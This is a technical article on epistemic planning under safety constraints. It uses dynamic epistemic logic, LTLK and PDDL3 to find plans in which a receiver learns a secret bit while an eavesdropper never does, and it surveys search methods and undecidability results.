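# Epistemic planning with safety constraints: finding and checking plans that never pass through a bad state

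## Background: worlds, knowledge, actions and plans

Epistemic planning is a branch of automated planning in which goals concern what agents know as well as the state of the world. A classical planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state of the world to a desired one, such as a parcel being at home instead of at the post office. An epistemic planner looks for a sequence that also brings about a desired state of knowledge, such as the receiver of a message knowing the code. A safety constraint specifies bad states that the plan must never pass through, such as an eavesdropper knowing the code.

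Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, shows why classical planning needs more than a small change to handle knowledge. In his example, a father has to collect his daughter's birthday present from one of two post offices but doesn't know which. Planners have long represented this kind of ignorance as a set of possible states of the world. If the father tries the first office, doesn't find the present and goes home, the world is as it was at the start (he is at home and the present is at the second office), but he now knows where the present is. The planner therefore has to track what he knows separately from the facts about the world. If the present is meant to be a surprise, the planner also has to track what the daughter knows, and perhaps what she thinks her father knows.

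Much of this literature uses dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), which combines epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief that Hintikka put into its modern form in 1962, with a way of describing actions that Baltag, Moss and Solecki introduced in 1998. Bolander and Andersen (2011), in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, turned DEL into a planning framework in which models of knowledge are the states, DEL's action descriptions are the actions, and DEL's update operation gives the next state. Aucher and Bolander, in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning*, credit Löwe and colleagues (2011), Aucher (2012), and Pardo and Sadrzadeh (2012) with independent versions of much the same idea. Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, hosted a meeting on planning with epistemic goals in January 2014 and a second one later. These meetings brought together logicians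 and researchers from knowledge representation and from planning, three communities that had previously worked largely apart.

### Worlds and knowledge

*Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Maubert, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber, 2019) defines an epistemic model M as a triple (W, R, V). W is a non-empty finite set of possible worlds. R contains one relation R_i for each agent i, and w R_i u means that when w is the actual world, agent i considers it possible that u is the actual world. V lists the facts that are true in each world. A pointed model, written M, w, is a model M with a world w chosen as the actual world.

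The language has the facts p, q and so on, the usual "not", "and" and "or", and for each agent i an operator K_i, "agent i knows that". Its truth condition carries most of the weight of the theory:

M, w ⊨ K_i φ if and only if M, u ⊨ φ for every world u with w R_i u.

An agent knows φ when φ holds in every world that the agent cannot rule out. Bolander and Andersen say that agent i *knows whether* φ when K_i φ ∨ K_i ¬φ holds, which we abbreviate as Kw_i φ. The modal depth of a formula is the largest number of nested knowledge operators in it. For example, Kw_i p has depth 1, and K_i ¬K_j p, "i knows that j does not know p", has depth 2.

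Bolander and Andersen require every R_i to be an equivalence relation, so that each agent's relation divides the worlds into separate groups. The agent knows which group contains the actual world but can't tell the worlds in that group apart. Maubert and colleagues start with arbitrary relations and impose the same requirement once the agents themselves act. Equivalence relations guarantee that whatever an agent knows is true, and that the agent knows what he does and does not know. They also allow an agent to be unsure but not mistaken, so weaker relations are needed for Aucher and Bolander's example, in which one agent privately learns p while the other believes that nothing has happened.

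A small example with two bits illustrates the definitions and can include a safety constraint. A sender c holds a secret code, a single bit p, and shares a second bit q, the pad, with a receiver a. An eavesdropper e hears everything anyone says in public. The two bits give four worlds, each named by the value of p followed by the value of q: 11, 10, 01 and 00. The actual world is 11, so both bits are true. The sender knows both bits, the receiver knows only q, and the eavesdropper knows neither.

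| Agent | Groups of worlds that the agent cannot tell apart |
|---|---|
| c (sender) | {11}, {10}, {01}, {00} |
| a (receiver) | {11, 01}, {10, 00} |
| e (eavesdropper) | {11, 10, 01, 00} |

The goal is Kw_a p, meaning that the receiver a knows whether p. The bad state is Kw_e p, meaning that the eavesdropper e knows whether p. Neither formula is true at the start. In world 11, the receiver cannot rule out 01, where p is false, so K_a p fails. K_a ¬p also fails because p is true in 11. The eavesdropper cannot rule out any of the four worlds, so Kw_e p fails too. Some formulas of depth 2 are already true. The sender c knows that the receiver does not know the code, since 11 is the only world that c considers possible and Kw_a p is false there. Both a and e know that c knows the code.

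Under the truth condition, an agent immediately knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, because if φ holds in every world the agent considers possible, so do all of φ's logical consequences. This idealisation is a strong assumption for a cryptographic example, because real ciphers often depend on the eavesdropper being unable to finish a computation. Here, secrecy can depend only on the eavesdropper lacking information.

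### Actions

An action model has almost the same structure as an epistemic model, but with a finite set of events in place of worlds. For each agent, a relation links the events that the agent cannot tell apart. Each event α has a precondition pre(α), a formula that must be true for α to occur, and postconditions, which determine how the event changes the facts. Bolander, Charrier and colleagues (2020), in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning*, write postconditions as assignments of the form p := ψ, which give p, after the event, the truth value that ψ had before it. So p := ⊤ (the formula that is always true) makes p true, p := ⊥ (the formula that is always false) makes it false, and p := p leaves it unchanged. An action is an action model in which the event that actually occurs is marked.

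Maubert and colleagues let ψ be any formula about facts, while Bolander and Andersen only allow an event to make a fact true, make it false or leave it unchanged. The simpler form is just as expressive, though Bolander points out that translating into it can make the action model exponentially larger.

Maubert and colleagues distinguish three classes of action that matter a great deal for how hard planning is:

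- A *public action* is one in which no agent confuses any two distinct events. Everybody sees exactly what happens. The action may change facts.
- A *public announcement* is a public action that leaves all facts as they are, so that only knowledge changes.
- A *propositional action* is one whose preconditions and postconditions mention facts only and contain no knowledge operator.

The third class overlaps the other two without containing them. A truthful public statement of "a does not know whether p" is a public announcement, but it is not propositional, because its precondition is ¬Kw_a p. Bolander gives a more everyday example of the same kind, in which the father telephones the post office and asks whether the present is there. The employee can answer "yes" only if they know it is there.

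In the two-bit example c has five actions.

| Action | Precondition in world 11 | Change of facts | Who sees what happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read p aloud | p | none | c, a, e |
| Announce the masked bit: "p equals q" | p ↔ q | none | c, a, e |
| Publish q | q | none | c, a, e |
| Do nothing | ⊤ | none | c, a, e |
| Reset: c sets p to true or to false | ⊤ | p := ⊤ or p := ⊥ | c, a |

Because c always speaks truthfully, each of the three statements needs a second version for the opposite case ("p is false", "p differs from q", "q is false"). The facts determine which version can occur, so we can count each pair as one action. These six versions, the two outcomes of reset and the single event of doing nothing make nine events. All five actions are propositional. The three statements and doing nothing are also public announcements, though doing nothing is a trivial one from which no one learns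 anything.

Reset is different, because e knows that c has set the bit but not to what value. Bolander and Andersen call such an action group observable by a set of agents alone, meaning that the agents in the set can tell all its events apart and the other agents can tell none of them apart. They illustrate this with the Sally–Anne test from child psychology. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne may or may not move it to a box while she is away. When Sally returns, she is aware of both possibilities and no longer knows where the marble is, although nobody has told her anything.

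### The product update

The operation that applies an action model to an epistemic model M is the product update. It builds the new model in three steps:

1. The new worlds are the pairs (w, α) of an old world w and an event α such that M, w ⊨ pre(α).
2. Agent i cannot tell (w, α) from (u, β) exactly when i could not tell w from u and cannot tell α from β.
3. A fact p is true at (w, α) exactly when its postcondition for α was true at w.

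If w was the actual world and α is the event that takes place, then (w, α) is the new actual world.

The masked announcement, a one-time pad of length one, has a single event, m, with precondition p ↔ q. The worlds 10 and 01 fail the precondition and drop out, which leaves (11, m) and (00, m), with the same facts as before. The receiver could already tell 11 from 00 because the pad bit differs, so by step 2 he can tell (11, m) from (00, m). In the actual world he therefore has only one possibility left, p is true in it, and K_a p holds. The eavesdropper could not tell 11 from 00, and a single event does not help her separate them. She still considers both worlds possible, one with p true and one with p false, so Kw_e p is false and she does not know the code. She has learned that the two bits are equal, and she knows that a now knows the code.

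For reset, every old world satisfies both preconditions, so the four worlds become eight. The entries below give the values of p and q afterwards.

| Old world | c sets p to true | c sets p to false |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 01 |
| 10 | 10 | 00 |
| 01 | 11 | 01 |
| 00 | 10 | 00 |

The sender can tell all eight apart. The receiver sees which column he is in and knows q, but he never learned the old value of p, so he cannot tell the first row from the third or the second from the fourth. Within a column, the rows he confuses agree on p, so he still knows its current value. The eavesdropper cannot tell any of the eight apart. After a reset, then, a knows whether p and e does not, so the goal holds, but for the new code rather than the original. A modeller who wants a to learn the original code has to store its value in a further fact that reset does not change.

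Half of the eight worlds are redundant. The first and third rows hold the same facts, and at each of them every agent considers the same combinations of facts possible, at every level of "she knows that he knows". Such worlds are called bisimilar. More exactly, two worlds are bisimilar if they belong to a set of pairs in which paired worlds have the same facts, and any world an agent considers possible at either one is paired with a world the same agent considers possible at the other. Merging bisimilar worlds here brings the model back to four worlds, with c and a knowing both bits and e knowing neither. Every formula about knowledge has the same truth value in the large model and the small one. Achilleos (2026) observes in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* that this remains so after any later action, so merging preserves all plans. Bolander regards merging as indispensable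 in practice. Without it, ten resets in a row would turn the four worlds into 4,096.

Merging does not always keep a model small. Bolander and colleagues describe two generals who must agree on an attack at dawn and whose only messenger may be captured on any trip. Sending him is a propositional action with two events, safe arrival and capture, which the sending general cannot tell apart. The model starts with two worlds and gains one with each of the first three successful deliveries. None of the new worlds is redundant, because each delivery adds another level of "he knows that I know". Public actions never cause this growth, because an announcement only deletes worlds and a public change of facts relabels those that remain.

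Under the product update, agents also forget nothing, because an agent who can tell two worlds apart can later tell the successors of one from the successors of the other. If no action changes the facts, an agent who learns the code therefore knows it from then on. Reset can end that knowledge, as Anne's move does for Sally. An eavesdropper who remembers the old code perfectly does not know a bit that c has since set out of her sight.

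### A variant with an uncertain eavesdropper

In the four-world example, the sender knows whether each fact is true. A second version adds a fact she is unsure about, r, which stands for "e already holds the pad". The eavesdropper knows whether r is true, but c and a do not. There are now eight worlds, each named by the values of p, q and r in that order. The actual world is 110, where both bits are true and e does not hold the pad.

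| Agent | Groups of worlds that the agent cannot tell apart |
|---|---|
| c | {110, 111}, {100, 101}, {010, 011}, {000, 001} |
| a | {110, 111, 010, 011}, {100, 101, 000, 001} |
| e | {110, 100, 010, 000}, {111, 011}, {101, 001} |

The label r means "e holds the pad" only because of the last row of the table. There, e cannot tell apart any of the four worlds in which r is false, but where r is true she confuses only worlds with the same q. She therefore does not know q in 110 but does in 111. The sender, c, cannot tell these two worlds apart, so she knows both bits but does not know whether e knows q. This is ignorance at depth 2, about another agent's knowledge, and a simple set of possible bit values could not have expressed it. The five actions carry over unchanged, since none of them involves r.

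### Histories and the plan existence problem

Repeated updates produce nested pairs such as ((11, α), β), which Maubert and colleagues flatten into sequences. A history is an initial world followed by the events so far, written w α₁ α₂ … αₙ, where each event's precondition was true when it occurred. A formula has the same truth value at a history as at the corresponding world of the n-th product. An agent cannot tell two histories apart exactly when they are equally long, he cannot tell their initial worlds apart, and he cannot tell apart their events at each position. In the four-world example, e confuses the history "11, c sets p to true" with "00, c sets p to false", but a does not. Because the lengths must match, every agent always knows how many steps have passed, including those in which c did nothing.

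Given a pointed epistemic model M, w, an action model and a goal formula φ, the plan existence problem is to decide whether some history that starts in w makes φ true. Achilleos and most other authors supply a list of separate actions instead of one action model, but Maubert and colleagues note that each form translates into the other in linear time. The five actions of the example become a single model that contains all nine events, in which no agent confuses events that belong to different actions. No algorithm solves the problem for every input. If an opponent can intervene between the steps, the planner needs a strategy instead of a fixed sequence.

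The planner in this definition stands outside the situation and knows which world is the actual one. Aucher and Bolander adopt the same viewpoint and call it the perfect external approach. The father in Bolander's example instead plans from the inside, so he has to start from every world he considers possible. He can take an action only if, in each of those worlds, at least one of its events can occur. The choice of viewpoint makes little difference in the four-world example, because c knows as much as any outsider. It matters more in the eight-world variant, where an outside planner knows that r is false but c does not.

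Applied to the four-world example with goal Kw_a p, the definition gives the following results for plans of one step.

| Action in world 11 | Worlds left | a knows whether p | e knows whether p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read p aloud | 11, 10 | yes | yes |
| Announce "p equals q" | 11, 00 | yes | no |
| Publish q | 11, 01 | no | no |
| Do nothing | 11, 10, 01, 00 | no | no |
| Reset (either value) | eight, or four after merging | yes | no |

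Three of the five actions solve the planning problem, including reading the code aloud. By the definition, this is as good a solution as the masked announcement, because the goal formula mentions only the receiver.

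## Stating the constraint: why a goal formula is not enough

Reading the code aloud counts as a solution because the plan existence problem puts no condition on how a plan reaches the goal. An obvious fix is to add the constraint to the goal. Let *goal* stand for Kw_a p (the receiver knows whether p) and *bad* for Kw_e p (the eavesdropper knows whether p). The new goal is then goal ∧ ¬bad. The masked announcement achieves it, but reading p aloud does not.

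### Checking only the last state

The repair can fail as soon as a plan has two steps. Suppose that c reads p aloud and then resets it.

| Moment | Worlds left | a knows whether p | e knows whether p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: start | 11, 10, 01, 00 | no | no |
| 1: after reading p aloud | 11, 10 | yes | yes |
| 2: after the reset | 11, 10, 01, 00 | yes | no |

The eavesdropper hears that p is true. The reset then gives p a value that she does not see, so the two worlds become four and she can't tell any of them apart. The receiver watches c set the bit and knows the result. The last state satisfies goal ∧ ¬bad, although e knew the code one step earlier. If the code opens a door, she may have had time to open it. A planner that prioritizes short plans would return a safe one here because the masked announcement takes a single step, but the goal formula does not exclude the longer plan.

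The failure occurs even when e sees the reset. Suppose c also has a public action with the postcondition p := q, which makes the pad bit the new code. After the reading, the worlds 11 and 10 remain, and p := q turns them into 11 and 00. The receiver can tell these apart by q, so he knows the new code. The eavesdropper saw the reset but does not know the new code, because she never knew q.

Both plans rely on changing a fact. A modeller who wants to protect the original code, rather than whatever bit c currently uses, can store it in a fact s that no action changes and define bad as Kw_e s. Since agents forget nothing, e still knows whether s is true at the end, so the final check catches the plan in the table.

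When all actions are public announcements, checking only the final state is enough for a larger class of formulas. Maubert, Murano and colleagues, in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Games with Epistemic Temporal Goals* (2020), the sequel to the paper on reachability games, observe that an announcement either leaves the epistemic model unchanged or removes at least one world. The remaining worlds keep their facts, and no agent gains a new possibility. So if K_i φ is true and φ can't become false in the remaining worlds, K_i φ stays true. By induction, a true formula stays true if it is built from facts, "and", "or" and knowledge operators, with negation applied only to facts. Kw_e p has this form, since it abbreviates K_e p ∨ K_e ¬p. If it is false after a series of announcements, it was false throughout, so an ordinary epistemic planner with the goal formula goal ∧ ¬bad is enough.

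The condition on negation matters. Suppose c wants to avoid any situation in which e has the pad while a still lacks the code (Kw_e q ∧ ¬Kw_a p), because a masked announcement would then inform both of them. Publishing q creates that situation, and reading p aloud afterwards ends it because a then knows the code. A check of only the final state therefore accepts this plan, even though both steps are public announcements.

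### Adding the constraint to every precondition

Classical planning has a standard way of checking every step. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "avoid condition" for a formula that must be false throughout a plan. One of the paper's methods adds the negation of this formula to the goal and to the precondition of every action. The plans for the altered task are then exactly the plans for the original task in which the avoid condition is never true. This equivalence is easy to see in classical planning, where a precondition only permits or forbids an action.

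In DEL a precondition also carries information. Agents who see the action learn that its precondition was true. The eight-world variant, in which c and a don't know whether e already holds the pad (r), shows what goes wrong. The masked announcement leaves four worlds:

| World | Does e hold the pad? | Does e now know the code? |
|---|---|---|
| 110 (actual) | no | no |
| 111 | yes | yes |
| 000 | no | no |
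| 001 | yes | yes |

Neither c nor a can tell 110 from 111. Suppose c now does nothing. With its original precondition ⊤, this action leaves all four worlds in place. With the strengthened precondition ¬Kw_e p, it deletes 111 and 001, so c and a come to know that e lacks the pad even though nothing happened. A planner that used the strengthened actions would return a two-step plan for the goal "c knows whether e holds the pad", but no plan achieves that goal with the original five actions, since none of them involves r.

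Looking one step ahead makes the problem worse. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) describes classical planners that use regression, which computes the weakest condition that must hold before an action to guarantee a given formula after it. To keep a formula true throughout a plan, these planners add its regression to each action's precondition. If we did the same in the eight-world variant, the masked announcement would require that e not know the code afterwards. It would then delete 111 and 001, and c and a would learn about the pad one step earlier.

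Constraints that don't involve knowledge can cause the same problem. If the bad state were simply r, the strengthened precondition ¬r would delete four of the eight worlds at the first step. Strengthening is harmless when no chain of confusions leads from a history that is not bad to a bad one. The original four-world example meets this condition because the masked announcement leaves only 11 and 00, and e doesn't know the code in either.

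Strengthening a precondition can also make an action non-propositional, as it does for the masked announcement, whose new precondition, (p ↔ q) ∧ ¬Kw_e p, refers to knowledge. Aucher, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014), in *Automata Techniques for Epistemic Protocol Synthesis*, note that plan existence is decidable for propositional actions but undecidable in general. Adding the constraint to the preconditions can therefore move a planning problem out of this decidable class.

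### Discarding bad histories

The remedy is to enforce the constraint in the search and leave the action models unchanged. The planner builds histories from the initial world and evaluates *bad* at each one as it is reached, including the initial history with no events. If *bad* is true, the planner discards the history without extending it. If *bad* is false and *goal* is true, the planner has found a safe plan.

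This test applies only to the actual history. In the eight-world variant, the planner keeps the history "110, masked announcement" because e doesn't know the code there. It also keeps 111 and 001 in the model, although *bad* is true in both, because c and a still consider one or the other possible. Keeping them is correct as long as the agents don't know that the planner avoids bad states. This assumption matters again when the agents themselves choose the actions.

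For Steinmetz and colleagues, preconditions and pruning both give correct classical plans, so the choice between them is about speed. Their basic search also prunes every state that satisfies the avoid condition. They add methods for recognising states that are not bad themselves but from which every route to the goal passes through a bad state. One method looks for traps. A trap is a set of states that a plan can leave only through a bad state, and any goal state in it is also bad. In the four-world example, publishing q leads into a trap if c cannot reset. The receiver a and the eavesdropper e then have the same information, and every remaining action is public, so any action that tells a the code also tells e. In Steinmetz and colleagues' experiments, these methods were often better than compilation or simple pruning, particularly at proving that no safe plan exists.

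### LTLK

To state what such a search enforces, we need formulas about whole sequences of states. LTLK, linear temporal logic with knowledge, adds two temporal operators to the language of knowledge: X φ, "φ holds at the next step", and φ U ψ, "φ holds until ψ holds". Its grammar is

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ | K_a φ.

Maubert and colleagues interpret these formulas at a moment i of a play π. In DEL, a play is an infinite sequence of histories, each of which extends the previous one by a single event. The history at moment i is π_i, and π_0 is the initial world. Facts, "not" and "or" work as before, and the other three clauses are:

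- π, i ⊨ X φ if and only if π, i+1 ⊨ φ.
- π, i ⊨ φ U ψ if and only if there is a moment j ≥ i with π, j ⊨ ψ, and π, k ⊨ φ for every k with i ≤ k < j.
- π, i ⊨ K_a φ if and only if π′, i ⊨ φ for every play π′ such that agent a cannot tell π′_i from π_i.

The formula F φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates ⊤ U φ, and G φ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. Both include the present moment.

A formula without temporal operators depends only on the history so far. It has the same truth value at moment i as in the corresponding world of the i-th product, provided that every history continues into at least one play. In the example, the option of doing nothing guarantees this. A formula with a temporal operator inside K_a describes what a knows about the future. For example, K_a F Kw_a p means that a knows he will eventually know the code. This is false at the start of the four-world example, even if c is about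 to make the masked announcement, because a cannot rule out the play in which c does nothing forever.

### The constraint patterns

Ordinary epistemic planning asks for F goal, and putting the constraint into the goal formula gives F (goal ∧ ¬bad). Safety until the goal is

¬bad U (goal ∧ ¬bad).

The second ¬bad is needed because φ U ψ requires φ only before ψ becomes true. Without it, reading p aloud would count as safe, since a and e learn the code at the same moment and e does not know it before then. The search that discards bad histories finds a plan exactly when some play satisfies the full formula.

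The formula G ¬bad ∧ F goal is true of a play that reaches the goal at some point and is never in a bad state, before or after. Each play in the table below starts in world 11 of the four-world example, and c does nothing after the listed actions.

| Actions | F goal | F (goal ∧ ¬bad) | ¬bad U (goal ∧ ¬bad) | G ¬bad ∧ F goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read p aloud | yes | no | no | no |
| Read p aloud, reset | yes | yes | no | no |
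| Masked announcement, publish q | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Masked announcement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| None | no | no | no | no |

Each formula implies the ones to its left, and the first three rows show that none of these implications can be reversed. In the third row, a learns the code safely at moment 1, but at moment 2 e combines the published pad with the announcement that p equals q and learns the code too. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the secret protects. Safety until the goal is enough if the code authorises a single transfer and a uses it immediately, but probably not if the bit is a medical result.

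Maubert and colleagues give an example with no goal to reach. Drones patrol an area divided into zones, and at every moment at least one drone must know whether each zone is safe:

G ⋀_zone ⋁_agent (K_agent safe_zone ∨ K_agent ¬safe_zone).

The large symbols mean "for every zone" and "for some agent". Because "for some agent" is inside G, one drone can hand a zone over to another, as long as at least one of them knows the zone's status at every moment. The formula has the form G ¬bad, where bad means that there is some zone whose status no drone knows. A drone can end this ignorance later by looking, so a check on only the last state would miss every temporary gap in the patrol.

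### Safety and liveness

A property of plays is a safety property if every play that violates it reaches a moment after which no continuation can satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every history has at least one continuation that satisfies it. In the example, G ¬bad is a safety property, since nothing that happens later can change the fact that e once knew the code. F goal is a liveness property, because c can always read p aloud, after which a knows it.

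Safety until the goal combines a safety property with a liveness property. The safety part requires that e not learn the code until after a moment when a knows it and e does not. The liveness part, F (goal ∧ ¬bad), requires that such a moment occur. If c reads p aloud first, she violates the safety part, and nothing she does later can change that. If she does nothing forever, she violates only the liveness part, since she could still act at any finite moment. During search, a planner can discard a history as soon as it breaks a safety property, but no finite history by itself proves that a play breaks a liveness property.

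By itself, G ¬bad is often too easy to satisfy. An idle sender never reveals anything, so a planner given only this formula can return an empty plan. A safety constraint therefore usually needs a goal as well. The patrol is an exception because a zone's status can change while no drone is observing it, so idle drones would soon violate the formula.

### Finite and infinite plans

LTLK describes infinite plays, whereas a plan in the plan existence problem is a finite sequence of actions. We can treat a plan as an infinite play by supposing that its last state continues for ever. Maubert and colleagues do this in one of their algorithms for public announcements, where a play that has run out of informative announcements stays in its last model. In the two-bit example, this means repeating "do nothing" for ever after the plan ends.

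On this reading, the two forms of safety coincide for any plan that stops as soon as it reaches the goal. No bad state has occurred up to that moment, and doing nothing changes neither facts nor knowledge, so none occurs later. The two forms differ if anything else can happen after the goal, for example if c carries out another plan or somebody else publishes the pad. To ensure safety for ever, a planner must also consider those later events.

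Aucher and colleagues generalise epistemic planning by allowing infinite sequences of events and objectives given by any formula that combines time and knowledge. They also look for a protocol, a set of plans that can branch, instead of a single sequence. Their language, CTL\*K, has an operator for "on every continuation", so a formula can require that all branches of the protocol avoid the bad state.

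### Trajectory constraints in classical planning

Classical planning already has a standard notation for constraints on the whole course of a plan. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, extended PDDL, the language used to state problems in the International Planning Competitions. In earlier versions, a plan was valid if its last state satisfied the goal. In PDDL3, the whole sequence of states must also satisfy the constraints. One of their examples is that a fragile block must never have anything on top of it. They also allow constraints in the description of a domain, because some are safety conditions or legal rules that every plan must respect even though breaking them is physically possible.

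Mantenoglou and colleagues work with five of these constraints. For a sequence of states s₀, …, s_n they have the following meanings.

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Always φ | φ holds in every state |
| Sometime φ | φ holds in at least one state |
| At most once φ | φ holds during at most one unbroken stretch |
| Sometime before (φ, ψ) | whenever φ holds, ψ held in a strictly earlier state |
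| Sometime after (φ, ψ) | whenever φ holds, ψ holds in the same state or a later one |

PDDL3 has no basic "until" operator and does not allow nested temporal operators, but it can still express safety until the goal. Together, "sometime goal" and "sometime before (bad, goal)" require that the goal occurs and that any bad state comes strictly after a goal state. This is equivalent to ¬bad U (goal ∧ ¬bad). If there are bad states, a goal state comes before the first one, so that goal state isn't bad. If there are none, any goal state satisfies the formula. Reading p aloud breaks the second constraint because e learns the code at the same moment as a.

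Another option is to translate the constraints into linear temporal logic on finite traces, which evaluates the same operators on a finite sequence of states. "Always" then covers only the states up to the last one, and "always eventually φ" requires only that φ be true in the last state. An unending duty such as the patrol therefore loses much of its content.

PDDL3 also has preferences, which are constraints that a plan may violate for a penalty. Gerevini and Long give each preference a weight and add up the weights of the violated ones, so a planner can violate one preference to avoid violating another with a greater weight. If avoiding leaks were only a preference, a planner could let e learn the code when keeping it secret would incur a larger penalty. Here, avoiding bad states is a strict constraint, so a plan may not pass through one even to avoid other penalties.

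In both the PDDL3 constraints and their finite-trace translations, φ and ψ describe facts and objects and have no operator for knowledge. A modeller could add an ordinary fact called "e knows p", but would then have to specify by hand how every action changes it. Publishing q reveals the code only if e has heard the masked announcement, so the description of "publish q" would have to account for earlier announcements, which the product update does automatically.

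One technique from these planners does carry over to the epistemic case: Mantenoglou and colleagues use "monitoring atoms", extra facts that record what has happened so far in the plan. We can add a fact b that starts false and give every event the postcondition b := b ∨ bad. After each event, b is true exactly when some earlier state was bad. Planning for the ordinary goal formula goal ∧ ¬bad ∧ ¬b then finds the same plans as discarding bad histories. In the plan "read p aloud, then reset", the reset makes b true, so the plan fails. Unlike a stronger precondition, the new postcondition deletes no worlds and doesn't change the agents' other knowledge. But the postcondition's formula mentions knowledge. Aucher and colleagues allow this in their general definition, but actions with such postconditions are not propositional.

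### Knowing how to reach a goal while maintaining a condition

Some work in logic makes the constraint part of a statement about ability. *Achieving while maintaining* (Li and Wang, 2016) starts from ordinary cases where how a goal is reached matters, such as getting rich without breaking the law. It introduces an operator Khm(ψ, χ, φ), which means that an agent knows how to guarantee φ, given ψ, while maintaining χ in between.

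Their models are graphs of states, with arrows that show where each action can lead. Khm(ψ, χ, φ) is true if there is a single finite sequence of actions that meets three conditions from every state where ψ holds:

1. The agent can always carry out the next action, whatever states the earlier ones led to.
2. Every state strictly between the start and the end satisfies χ.
3. Every state in which the sequence can end satisfies φ.

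The same sequence must work from all ψ-states, so the definition covers an agent who knows only that ψ is true.

χ applies only to the states between the endpoints, so a one-step plan satisfies any χ. Li and Wang write Khm(ψ ∧ χ, χ, φ ∧ χ) to include the start and the end. The difference matters when an agent joins two plans. Suppose the states of the graph are the epistemic models of the two-bit example and χ is the condition that e does not know the code. Reading p aloud takes c from the start to a state where everyone knows the code, and reset takes her from there to a state where only c and a know it. Each is a one-step plan, so each trivially maintains χ. Joined, they form the plan that the final check wrongly accepted, and the state between them violates χ.

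Li and Wang's axiom for joining plans excludes this case. We can conclude Khm(p, o, q) from Khm(p, o, r) and Khm(r, o, q) only if every r-state also satisfies the constraint o. Their earlier operator didn't need this condition because it had no intermediate constraint. They prove that their axioms are sound and complete, so the axioms yield exactly the formulas that are true in all models of this kind.

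The logic has one agent and no operator for what anyone else knows. In the example, the modeller would have to compute the epistemic models first and then label the states in which e knows the code. The logic's plans are also finite, so it can't require e to remain ignorant after the plan ends. LTLK can express both requirements, but it describes only what happens in a play. Specifying which agents can bring that play about requires the strategy operators of logics such as ATL\*K.

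## Finding a safe plan when nothing opposes it

If only c acts, discarding bad histories is the main step in finding a plan that is safe until the goal. A complete procedure also needs an order for extending histories and a way to detect when nothing new is left to try.

### The search

The planner keeps a list of pointed models, each with the plan that led to it.

1. Evaluate *bad* and *goal* in the initial model. If *bad* is true, no safe plan exists. If *bad* is false and *goal* is true, return the empty plan. Otherwise put the initial model on the list.
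2. Take the model with the shortest plan off the list. If the list is empty, no safe plan exists.
3. For each available event whose precondition is true in the actual world, compute the product update and merge bisimilar worlds.
4. Drop every result in which *bad* is true. If *goal* is true in one of the others, return its plan.
5. Drop every result that matches an earlier model, put the rest on the list and go back to step 2.

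Step 5 loses no solutions, because what c can do next depends on the current pointed model and not on how she got there.

Suppose c wants to retire the pad by making it public, but still wants a to know the code. The goal is now Kw_a p ∧ Kw_e q, and the bad state is Kw_e p as before. Six events can occur in world 11. Reading p aloud makes *bad* true, and doing nothing gives back the initial model. The masked announcement, publishing q and the two outcomes of reset give four new models, none of which satisfies the goal. c can't publish q after the masked announcement, since e would then work out the code. But she can publish q and then reset p, and the planner returns this two-step plan. Afterwards e knows the pad, but it no longer helps her learn the code, and a knows the new code from watching c choose it.

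Without reset, the search covers only three models: the initial one, the one after the masked announcement and the one after publishing q. Every further step either changes nothing or gives e the code, so the planner reports that no safe plan exists. If c did not mind e learning the code, she could reach the goal by reading p aloud and publishing q.

Both searches stop because the example has finitely many different models. The two generals problem has infinitely many, because the model in Bolander and colleagues gains a world with every successful delivery. If the goal were to change a fact that no action affects, the planner would keep adding messenger trips forever. A constraint can sometimes make such a search finite. For example, if *bad* is "a knows that b knows of the attack", it becomes true when the messenger returns from his first trip, and the search ends there because the generals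 have no other action available.

Since the planner tries shorter plans first and each model has finitely many successors, it finds a safe plan whenever one exists, but it can't always establish that there is none. For G ¬bad without a goal, the search can always establish that c cannot continue safely for ever, because if every safe history eventually gets stuck, there are only finitely many to search. But unless a model repeats, no finite search proves that c can continue safely for ever.

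### Why no algorithm covers every problem

A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input. Aucher and Bolander prove that plan existence is undecidable by using planning to simulate a two-counter machine, a simple computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold natural numbers. An instruction can add one to a counter, jump to another instruction, or test a counter, jumping if it is zero and subtracting one otherwise. Minsky showed in 1967 that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it halts.

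In the simplest version of the proof, three chains of worlds lead away from the actual world. The length of one chain encodes the current line number, and the lengths of the other two encode the counters. To add one to a counter, the action model uses three events. The first copies every world in the chain except the last, the second copies the last world, and the third copies the second-to-last world again, which makes the chain one world longer. The events' preconditions identify these worlds by their distance from the end of the chain, which a formula with nested knowledge operators can express.

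Each action can occur only when the line-number chain has the right length for its instruction, so the planner can only run the program. The goal formula is true when the machine reaches its "halt" line, so a plan exists exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that decides whether a plan exists would therefore decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

These chains have dead ends, which equivalence relations rule out. Aucher and Bolander avoid the dead ends by replacing each world with a cluster of three and using two agents. So plan existence is undecidable for two agents who are never mistaken, even if no action changes a fact. With one such agent it is decidable, because every formula about a single agent's knowledge is equivalent to one of depth 1, so there are only finitely many models to distinguish.

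Charrier, Maubert and Schwarzentruber later showed in *On the Impact of Modal Depth in Epistemic Planning* (2016) that planning without factual change is undecidable when preconditions can have depth 2. Bolander and colleagues still listed depth 1 without factual change as open in 2020, but Achilleos proved in 2026 that this case is undecidable too.

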